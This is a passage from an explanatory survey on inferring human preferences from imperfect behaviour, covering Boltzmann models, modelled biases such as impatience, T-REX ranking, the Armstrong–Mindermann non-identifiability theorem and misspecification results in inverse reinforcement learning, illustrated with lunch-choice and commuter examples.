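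The two assumptions differ on when an observer can trust a choice. Plott's hypothesis allows early choices to be wrong in a consistent direction, as long as practice eventually corrects them. An observer who uses a Boltzmann model with a fixed β can learn from someone who has had no practice, but has to assume that the person's errors are random from the first choice.

Suppose the pull towards cake disappears halfway through the record, perhaps because the person has noticed feeling sleepy every afternoon. They choose cake 70% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second. An observer who follows Plott would use only the second half and correctly infer that salad is worth 0.65 more. An observer who applies the Boltzmann model to the whole record sees cake chosen 52% of the time and infers that cake is worth about 0.08 more.

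But Plott's observer does no better if the pull never fades, or if the person's later choices have drifted towards something irrelevant, as selling prices did in repeated markets. Binmore would go further and ignore the beginner's choices altogether. The nearest equivalent in the formula is to set β to zero for those choices, so that they don't affect the inferred preferences.

### Writing the mistake into the model

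An observer who knows what kind of mistake people make can include it in the formula for their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for impatience and false beliefs. It keeps the Boltzmann noise but changes the assumption about how the person calculates value.

They modelled impatience with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. People who discount this way change their minds as a reward gets closer. With k = 1 and time in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

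Evans and colleagues used a small map of places to eat, on which Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. To see how this can happen, suppose a donut gives Alice a utility of 10 when she arrives and −6 one step later, while the café gives her 4 and then another 8. The donut shop is three steps from where she starts, and the café is two steps beyond it.

| Where Alice is | Donut shop | Vegetarian café |
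| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.8 |
| At the donut shop door | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7.0 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.3 |
| Without any discounting | 4 | 12 |

Economists would call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated person with the same tastes, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, knows she would give in at the door and takes a longer route that avoids it. Beth's detour is useful to the observer because it makes little sense for someone who simply prefers donuts and none for someone who is indifferent.

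The observer starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and amount of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path. In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The method still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without this kind of impatience inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as random error.

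Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, that isn't a clear majority, but it does show that many people don't assume someone's most frequent choice is what they value most. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated several explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

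Human judgments are an imperfect standard for such a method, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The method and the judges might share a false belief about why people eat donuts. The experiments also didn't involve a real walker with known tastes, so agreement with the judges can show only that the inferences seem reasonable.

Adding biases to the model can also increase the number of explanations that fit. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the routes without telling them what the walker liked or knew, explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, both in their answers and in the model. Observing more varied trips can sometimes help tell the explanations apart, but someone has to list the possible biases first. Other researchers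 have tried to learn the bias from behaviour.

Two more recent methods model limits on memory and attention. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats a person as acting sensibly on beliefs that have become inaccurate, for example because they have forgotten part of what they saw. In a navigation task, it estimated how quickly a simulated user forgot things, using fewer than 100 observed steps. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) presents a method for inferring what a decision-maker tends to overlook and applies it to simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A driver who passes very close to a parked van may not mind the risk or may not have noticed the van, and an observer who mistakes one for the other will misjudge what the driver wants.

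Both papers estimate the person's limitations and test their methods on simulated behaviour. These tests show that the calculations can recover a bias when the researchers have assumed the right kind of bias, but real drivers may overlook things for reasons other than the assumed ones.

### Trusting some answers less

An observer who can't describe a bias exactly may still be able to recognise answers that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use this idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns a reward function from the comparisons, usually with the Boltzmann formula and the same β for everyone. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability D that each comparison reflects a bias,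 and then set:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how high the probability of bias can be before a comparison is distrusted, and k sets how sharply trust falls around that threshold. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

They tested the method on two collections of questions designed to bring out biases. In one well-known example, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. The researchers labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, to imitate unreliable human judges. Language models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained the usual way,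 and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Most people would agree that the common answer about Linda is a mistake, but it is harder to say whether a particular choice of cake is a mistake. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences that bias may hide, and their method relies on the language model to detect when this has happened.

The lunch counter example shows how much the result depends on the language model. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability of bias to every choice of cake and 10% to every choice of salad. The reward function that best fits 70 cakes and 30 salads then makes salad worth about 3.9 more than cake. If the person's bias towards cake is 1.5, the true difference is 0.65, so the method gets the order right but greatly exaggerates the difference, because it discounts nearly all the evidence for cake. If the person simply likes cake, the method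 gets the order wrong too. The exaggeration hardly matters in the Linda problem, where the aim is only to find the correct answer.

### Learning from attempts in order of quality

People can often recognise a good performance that they couldn't give themselves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this ability to train machines that outperform their teachers. Earlier IRL methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a machine that learns from a poor player tends to play poorly too.

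Their method, T-REX, starts with a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to score each moment so that the moments of a better demonstration add up to more. The probability that demonstration B is better than A takes the Boltzmann form, with β set to 1:

P(B better than A) = exp(total score of B) / (exp(total score of A) + exp(total score of B))

A second program then learns by trial and error to earn as high a score as possible. If a simulated robot gets further in the higher-ranked demonstrations, the network may learn to reward distance, and the second program can make the robot go further than it did in any demonstration. A reward of zero for everything would make all demonstrations equally good, so even one pair with different ranks rules it out.

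Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each. It beat the best demonstration in seven of them. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

In Hero, the learned reward was a poor guide to good play, and T-REX scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward favored long, close games, probably because the better demonstrations had lasted longer. T-REX got its huge score in Q*bert by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted real scores badly in that game, so the success was partly luck.

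Most of these demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked their games by the true score. Brown and colleagues also tried less reliable rankings, by asking people online to watch pairs of games and say which was better. After they combined six opinions for each pair and removed ties and uncertain answers, the rankings were correct between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight. When it learned from accurately ranked recordings of human beginners, it beat the best human in three games out of five.

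The rankings can contain many errors as long as they are right on the whole. The method assumes that people judge better than they act, which is plausible for video games and may also be true of choosing lunch. If the person at the counter looks back over the month and ranks the salad days higher, a system that learns from the ranking will infer a preference for salad, even though they took cake more often. But they might rank the days differently when hungry, and then the ranking would reflect the same pull toward cake as their choices.

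Brown and colleagues also tried the method without a judge, ordering demonstrations by when the learner had produced them on the assumption that later attempts were better. On three simulated robots, the results were mostly similar to those from accurate rankings. Plott makes almost the same assumption when he treats practised choices as closer to what people want.

The assumption was safe for the robots because they learned from the true reward, so practice improved their performance. In a market, people may instead move towards a price, like the person in Tufano's model whose asks fell towards 40p. A system that treats later choices as better will conclude that lower asks are better. If it also extrapolates, as T-REX does, it may ask for less than 40p on the person's behalf, which the person would never have done. Real behaviour can overshoot too, as bids did in the experiments by Braga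 and colleagues.

### Comparing people of different skill

A ranking shows who did better but not by how much. Poiani and colleagues ask what an observer could learn from knowing roughly how much worse each person does than an optimal expert. They start with one such expert and add others who each fall short of the expert by no more than a known amount. They give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and new recruits.

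Suppose the best driver brakes late into a corner and a slightly slower one brakes early. The best driver's choice shows only that braking late is at least as good. If the observer also knows that the slower driver loses no more than ξ by braking early, then the difference in reward between the two can't exceed ξ:

0 ≤ reward for braking late − reward for braking early ≤ ξ

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 on a driver's loss rules out a quarter of the reward pairs consistent with the best driver's choice, and a limit of 0.1 rules out 81%. The observer learns most from drivers who choose differently from the best driver but do nearly as well. The observer learns nothing more from a driver who copies the best one, or from a driver whose losses could be of any size.

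Poiani and colleagues ran a small experiment on a simulated forest-management problem with ten states and two actions. With only the optimal expert, an action the expert avoided could have been worse by as much as 10. The additional experts reduced this maximum substantially for many actions. But the researchers calculated each expert's loss from the true reward, which an observer of real people is trying to find.

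They also derive limits on the expert's loss that don't require knowing the true reward, but these can be too loose to help. Suppose an expert wants the same things as the optimal expert but uses a different discount factor. If the optimal expert's factor is 0.9 and the other's is 0.89, the other loses at most about 1.8. If the other's factor is 0.8, the limit is 10, which is the largest loss possible anyway.

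*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a perfect expert. The observer declares a maximum loss for each demonstrator and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that, with suitable demonstrators, the set narrows toward the reward functions under which the unseen best policy is optimal. They also construct cases where methods based on Boltzmann-like noise or on rankings retain an error of a fixed size, while the error of their own method can become arbitrarily small. One reason is that fitting a noise model tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. Their experiments on a small map and on training a language model agreed with the theory.

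The method can be more cautious than the Boltzmann model. Suppose the observer assumes that the person at the lunch counter loses at most 0.3 per lunch on average. If salad is better, the person loses the difference in value on the 70% of days when they take cake, so salad can be better by at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If cake is better, they lose on only 30% of days, so cake can be better by up to 1. The observer doesn't have to decide yet which the person prefers. But if salad is really worth 0.65 more, the person loses about 0.46 per lunch, and the limit of 0.3 rules out the true value.

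All the demonstrators must also want the same thing. This is reasonable for racing drivers, but diners have different tastes, and a salad-lover's lunches are no evidence of what a cake-lover wants. An observer could instead treat one person in two situations as two demonstrators. Suppose the same person takes salad 90% of the time when ordering a day ahead. The table shows what the observer can infer from both sets of choices, depending on which set the observer trusts more.

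| Declared maximum loss at the counter | Declared maximum loss when ordering ahead | Salad can be better by up to | Cake can be better by up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Swapping the two limits shifts the range from mostly favouring salad to mostly favouring cake, even though the person's choices haven't changed. Bernheim and Rangel faced the same problem when they had to decide which of Joe's cafeteria visits to exclude. A stopwatch can help the observer set the limits for a racing driver, but neither record of lunch choices shows whether people choose better a day ahead or at the counter, so the observer has to decide.

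## Can preferences and biases be learned together from behaviour alone?

An observer who doesn't know which mistakes a person makes could try to learn the mistakes and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that many combinations of the two always fit the person's behaviour. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already doubted, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), that enough data would leave only one. The observer therefore has to add an assumption that can't be learned from the behaviour.

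### Perfect prediction isn't enough

Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after seeing any sequence of events. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this version of the problem is far from solved.

The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so it passes the test researchers normally use to judge a model. But a machine that follows it will copy the person's mistakes too. The machine can do better than the person only if it has a model of their errors. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought", because without it the machine can't work out which parts of the person's behaviour to drop.

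He accepts that crude error models work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that brain science will resolve the problem. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to learn by asking what a person wants.

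### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for a behavioural model in its most general form. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward function together explain a person's behaviour if:

p(R) = π

Suppose every day someone chooses cake over salad, then takes the stairs instead of the lift. The table shows four pairs that explain this policy, and what a machine would choose to maximise the person's reward under each pair.

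| Planner | Rewards | What the machine would choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the higher reward | Cake 1, salad 0; stairs 1, lift 0 | Cake and stairs |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | Cake −1, salad 0; stairs −1, lift 0 | Salad and lift |
| Indifferent: picks cake and stairs whatever the rewards are | All 0 | Anything |
| Tempted: picks sweet food if there is any, otherwise the higher reward | Cake 0, salad 1; stairs 1, lift 0 | Salad and stairs |

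All four pairs predict the same behaviour every day, so watching for longer won't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the third row. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can return that policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Opposite rewards can fit ordinary behaviour as well as implausible cases like the anti-rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house that only one hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he holds that hand, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

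If we could read the procedure in Alice's head and knew what each part of it stood for, we might see whether she based her play on the cards or on Bob's manner. In practice, we would watch her play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

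Even a perfect chooser's behaviour fits many reward functions, but an observer can remove most of that ambiguity by watching the person in enough different environments. If the planner is unknown, new environments don't help, because an indifferent planner can reproduce whatever the person does in all of them. The reward functions in the table also differ on which lunch is best today, whereas those that fit a perfect chooser all give the same answer about what is best in the setting the observer watched.

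The possible losses are large. Suppose a machine must choose cake or salad for someone's lunch, knowing only that the reward for each lies between −1 and 1. If it always picks cake, the person may lose 2 per lunch, because salad might be worth 1 and cake −1. If it tosses a coin, the person loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the machine does, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

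### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask if this would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any pair that explains the policy. One short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. So K(policy) ≤ K(pair) + a, where a is small.
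2. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into an indifferent planner that always returns that policy, with rewards of zero. So K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(policy) + b, where b is small.
3. Together, these give K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(pair) + a + b for every pair that fits, including the simplest one.

The indifferent pair is therefore always at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. The same is true of a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Negating both the planner and the rewards reverses any explanation without changing the policy. So if the person in the fourth row really is tempted by cake, there is an explanation of nearly the same length in which they want cake and the lift.

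The argument assumes a programming language in which these conversions are short. A language could instead write the true pair as a single character and everything else at enormous length, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. The argument also allows any planner, however strange. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Asking only for a simple reward function favours rewards of zero, and asking only for a simple planner favours one under which every habit counts as a goal.

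But even a small difference in complexity between two pairs may matter. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If people really do choose by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their policy might contain the true pair. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer because it needs extra lines, so a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair.

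Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is unlikely, but they don't prove it. Their main reason is that a believable pair has to specify how large each of a person's biases is in every situation, and the policy doesn't contain this information. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour without finding one. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, since a planner that minimises is about as easy to program as one that maximises.

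Another objection is that the same argument would count against physics, because physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and one could invent absurd divisions there too. But any division that fits the observations is good enough for predicting what will happen. A machine acting on someone's behalf needs the right division between preferences and biases, because the lunch it serves them depends on which division it uses.

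### Learning the mistakes where the answer is known

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data while assuming as little as possible. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

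They began by assuming a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner could be anti-rational in every task, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The observer first trains a neural network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

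Shah and colleagues tested both versions on twelve simulated agents moving around small mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Six agents made no random errors. One of these was optimal, two had the kinds of impatience that Alice and Beth showed on their way to the café, one was short-sighted, and two misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. Each version had 8,000 demonstrations, and the one that used known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the actual reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

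| Method | Average score, agents without noise | Average score, agents with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the agent is optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |
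| Exact calculation for a nearly optimal agent, without a neural network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner did better overall than assuming a wrong one, but the neural network only approximated a planner, which reduced its accuracy. Among the agents without noise, the exact calculation scored highest even though five of the six were biased, so the network's imprecision did more harm than a wrong assumption. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with this loss. That seems too pessimistic for the noisy agents, where the exact calculation did badly.

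The method with no near-optimal start illustrates the theorem. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the optimal agent's moves after rearranging the walls. This method predicted 72% of the moves, more than any other, yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the moves but achieved 98% of the maximum reward. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at inferring rewards, as Christiano warned.

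A more recent method, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), does not use a planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In the mazes that Shah and colleagues designed, the method scored close to the maximum for every kind of agent. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the goal. The arm covered 82% of the distance on average when it learned from the inferred rewards, compared with 90% when it learned from the true rewards.

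Training with known rewards can work even for something like an anti-rational planner. Some of the simulated arms reached for the mirror image of their goal, and a network trained on enough examples can learn to reverse this. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method does as well as the demonstrations allow, provided the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

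That condition is hard to meet with people. The $2 card gives an experimenter one task with a known reward, if we assume that its owner wants more money. But people may make different mistakes when they sell a house, and Shah and colleagues concede that people's biases probably differ between kinds of task.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption "normative" if it favours one pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. No observation of the person's behaviour can show that such an assumption is right. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Bernheim and Rangel made normative assumptions when they decided which of Joe's cafeteria visits to exclude, and so did Shah and colleagues when they assumed near-optimality.

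People's regrets are a natural source of such assumptions. Suppose the person at the lunch counter says every afternoon that they wish they had taken the salad. If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, the rational explanation in the table no longer fits. The anti-rational and tempted explanations still fit, because the person wants salad in both. To choose between them, the observer also needs the person to say something about the stairs.

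The complaint is also behaviour, so without the assumption it has many explanations too. The person may love cake and enjoy grumbling, or may want to sound health-conscious in front of a colleague. People hide their regret when a relative gives them a disappointing present, and a few regret nearly everything they do. The online essay *Normative assumptions* extends the idea from regret to other things people say about themselves. An observer could ask people when their regrets are sincere, but would then have to assume that they answer accurately.

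Still, a few assumptions of this kind can make the rest of the data useful. If the observer trusts what a person says they want, and the person's actions usually help them get it, the simplest explanation is that the person is mostly rational. Actions that don't help are then evidence about particular biases.

People often agree about whether someone else's choice was a mistake. Almost everyone would say that the last digits of a social security number shouldn't affect what someone pays for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people who agree about such cases must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A machine could perhaps learn these assumptions from human judgements.

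The agreement is limited, though. When Evans and colleagues showed people three trips past a donut shop, only about half thought the walker preferred the café. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that learned from such judgements would therefore reflect the judges' culture, and perhaps also the arguments they had heard most recently.

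### What practice would supply

The discovered-preferences hypothesis makes a different normative assumption, that people's choices become nearly optimal with practice. This would rule out the anti-rational explanation in the table, because someone who disliked cake would stop taking it after enough lunches. It would also rule out the tempted explanation if the person had practised for long enough.

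In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer could infer from someone who is still learning. In their example, a system recommends films to a viewer who tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. The system sees the viewer's choices but not how much they enjoyed each film.

In their first model, the person's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total loss after T lunches is at most 2√T, the average loss is at most 0.2 after 100 lunches and 0.02 after 10,000. The observer can then simply guess that whatever the person chose last time is best. Someone who followed these guesses would lose at most 1 more in total than the person did.

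But the observer can't learn how much better the best option is than the others. If a diner takes cake every day from the start, the model fits whether they love cake or don't care what they eat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can learn the size of the preference for every such learner. That size matters if the machine has to make trade-offs the person never faced, such as whether to pay extra for cake.

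The observer can infer more in their second model. The person's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, but they keep making random Boltzmann errors, so how often they choose each option still indicates how much they value it. The observer's average error also shrinks towards zero if the observer knows β, the number that sets how reliably the person picks better options, and the person never entirely stops choosing any option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a poor model of human limitations, since the person must eventually estimate every reward correctly.

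Both models assume that the person converges on the truth. The observer can't check this without already knowing the rewards. In Tufano's vinegar markets, an observer who assumed that practised choices were nearly optimal would take each group's last prices as its true valuation, and could not tell from any one group's prices that the market had shaped them.

Even people who have a definite preference and learn from experience may stop exploring too early. Many players in the fruit game did, so their average loss might never have reached zero. Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to be optimal, but the maximum loss that the observer declares for each person is also a normative assumption. If the observer sets it high enough to allow for any possible mistake, every reward function fits the behaviour again.

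An experimenter who sets the rewards can test whether practice brings people close to the optimal choice. In Cason and Plott's experiment with $2 cards, practice helped, but most students still asked for the wrong price the second time. An observer who expects house sellers to improve in the same way is making a further assumption that a record of house sales can't confirm.

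## How wrong can the behavioural model be before the inferred preferences fail?

An observer who can't learn the behavioural model from behaviour has to choose one beforehand, and real people won't follow it exactly. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. Observers could tolerate it, and psychologists could gradually reduce it, if an almost accurate model gave almost accurate preferences. But if a slight error in the model could reverse the inferred preferences, an observer couldn't trust any inference from behaviour without some other way to check it. Theorems published since 2023 mostly support the more pessimistic view, while simulations from 2020 to 2022 are more mixed.

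### When a model counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The function g is how the person really turns rewards into behaviour, and f is how the observer thinks they do it. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under f:

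f(R′) = g(R*)

The observer has unlimited data, so any error in R′ comes from the model. In a follow-up, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f robust to g, within a tolerance ε, if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the observer would have done well enough with a correct model.
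3. The observer's model can produce every policy that the person might follow.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most. A single pair of reward functions that violates it is enough to make the model not robust, even if every other pair satisfies it.

The numerical difference between two reward functions can misrepresent how much the preferences they describe differ. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences as they were. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for eating cake are close together as numbers but imply opposite choices. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called STARC. It first removes anything that can't affect which policy is better, such as rewards that later cancel. It then scales each reward function to length one and takes half the straight-line distance between the two.

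For a single repeated choice, the first step just subtracts the average reward. Suppose cake is worth 3 to someone, soup 2 and salad 1. The table shows how far some inferred rewards are from the truth.

| Inferred rewards (cake, soup, salad) | Distance from the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.14 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means both reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who decides that the person cares about nothing always gets a distance of 0.5, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is of very little use. If the distance is small, the person can lose only a small share of what is at stake when a machine pursues the inferred rewards. With a large distance, some change of policy that looks like an improvement under those rewards will leave the person much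 worse off.

### The three standard models

The 2023 paper uses two criteria instead of this distance. The first is that the inferred rewards have the same best policies as the true ones. The second, which is stricter, is that they put all policies in the same order. The paper covers three models of behaviour, namely optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, which trades off reward against randomness.

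| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole order right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The temperature is another name for β, and getting it wrong is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Even when the optimality model is correct, it can't recover the whole preference order, because a perfect chooser never shows which of two inferior options is worse.

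In the Boltzmann row, an observer who ignores a bias can still identify the better lunch as long as the bias is smaller than the difference in value. Suppose salad is worth 0.65 more than cake to the person at the lunch counter, but they also feel a pull towards cake. If the pull adds 0.4 to the log-odds of taking cake, they still take salad 56% of the time, and the observer infers that salad is worth 0.25 more, which is too little but in the right direction. If the pull is 1.5, as in the earlier example, the observer gets the order wrong. Even when the order is right, a machine using the 0.25 estimate would refuse to pay an extra 0.4 for salad, which would leave the person worse off.

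Skalse and Abate later found exactly when the Boltzmann model is robust to a person's mistakes, for any given error tolerance. The person must always behave like a Boltzmann chooser whose rewards differ from the person's true rewards by no more than that tolerance.

### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90

This condition rules out some errors that look tiny. Suppose a commuter can walk straight to the office or go through the park, and takes the park route 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the park route must be worth 1 more. Let a be the reward for entering the park and b the reward for leaving it one step later, with all other rewards at zero. The commuter's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. The observer will then accept any rewards that satisfy:

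a + 0.91 × b = 1

| Entering the park (a) | Leaving the park (b) | Value of the park route at 0.91 | Value of the park route at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3.55 | 5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| −454 | 500 | 1 | −4 |

All three rows fit every choice the commuter has made. If a machine used the last row and later learned the correct discount factor, it would keep the commuter out of the park. An observer who had assumed 0.90 from the start couldn't make this mistake, because every set of rewards that fits would make the park route worth 1.

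Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference. They point out that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have the exact number.

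The same is true of beliefs about the effects of actions. One of their examples is a person crossing a slippery grid. When the person tries to step right, they are equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. They might get a reward of 1 for each of these moves, or −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the person heads right in both cases. On firm ground, the person would go right with the first set of rewards and left with the second. An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is firm will infer the first set of rewards in both cases.

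A third result covers small disturbances of any kind. If the behavioural model is continuous, so that a slight change in rewards only slightly changes behaviour, it can't guarantee any bound below 1, the maximum, on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Someone who values cake 0.01 more than salad chooses cake 50.25% of the time, while someone who values salad 0.01 more chooses cake 49.75% of the time, so a disturbance of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

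Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't very worrying, since a person who is almost indifferent between two lunches loses little by getting the wrong one. But requiring the rewards to be large doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards may cancel almost completely, as those for the park do. Also, someone who splits their lunches almost evenly may care a great deal which one they get and choose very badly.

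### What if the rewards can't be so extreme?

The last row of the park table is possible only if the commuter suffers enormously on entering a park and is overjoyed to leave it. If no reward can be larger than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the park route by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out some reward functions beforehand without ruling out the true one.

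Two papers from 2026 get better guarantees this way or by measuring the error directly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, with weights of limited size. Its method chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. If the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that compares people's judgements while misjudging the state of the world. The misjudgement adds a term to the error in the inferred rewards, on top of the usual one for limited data.

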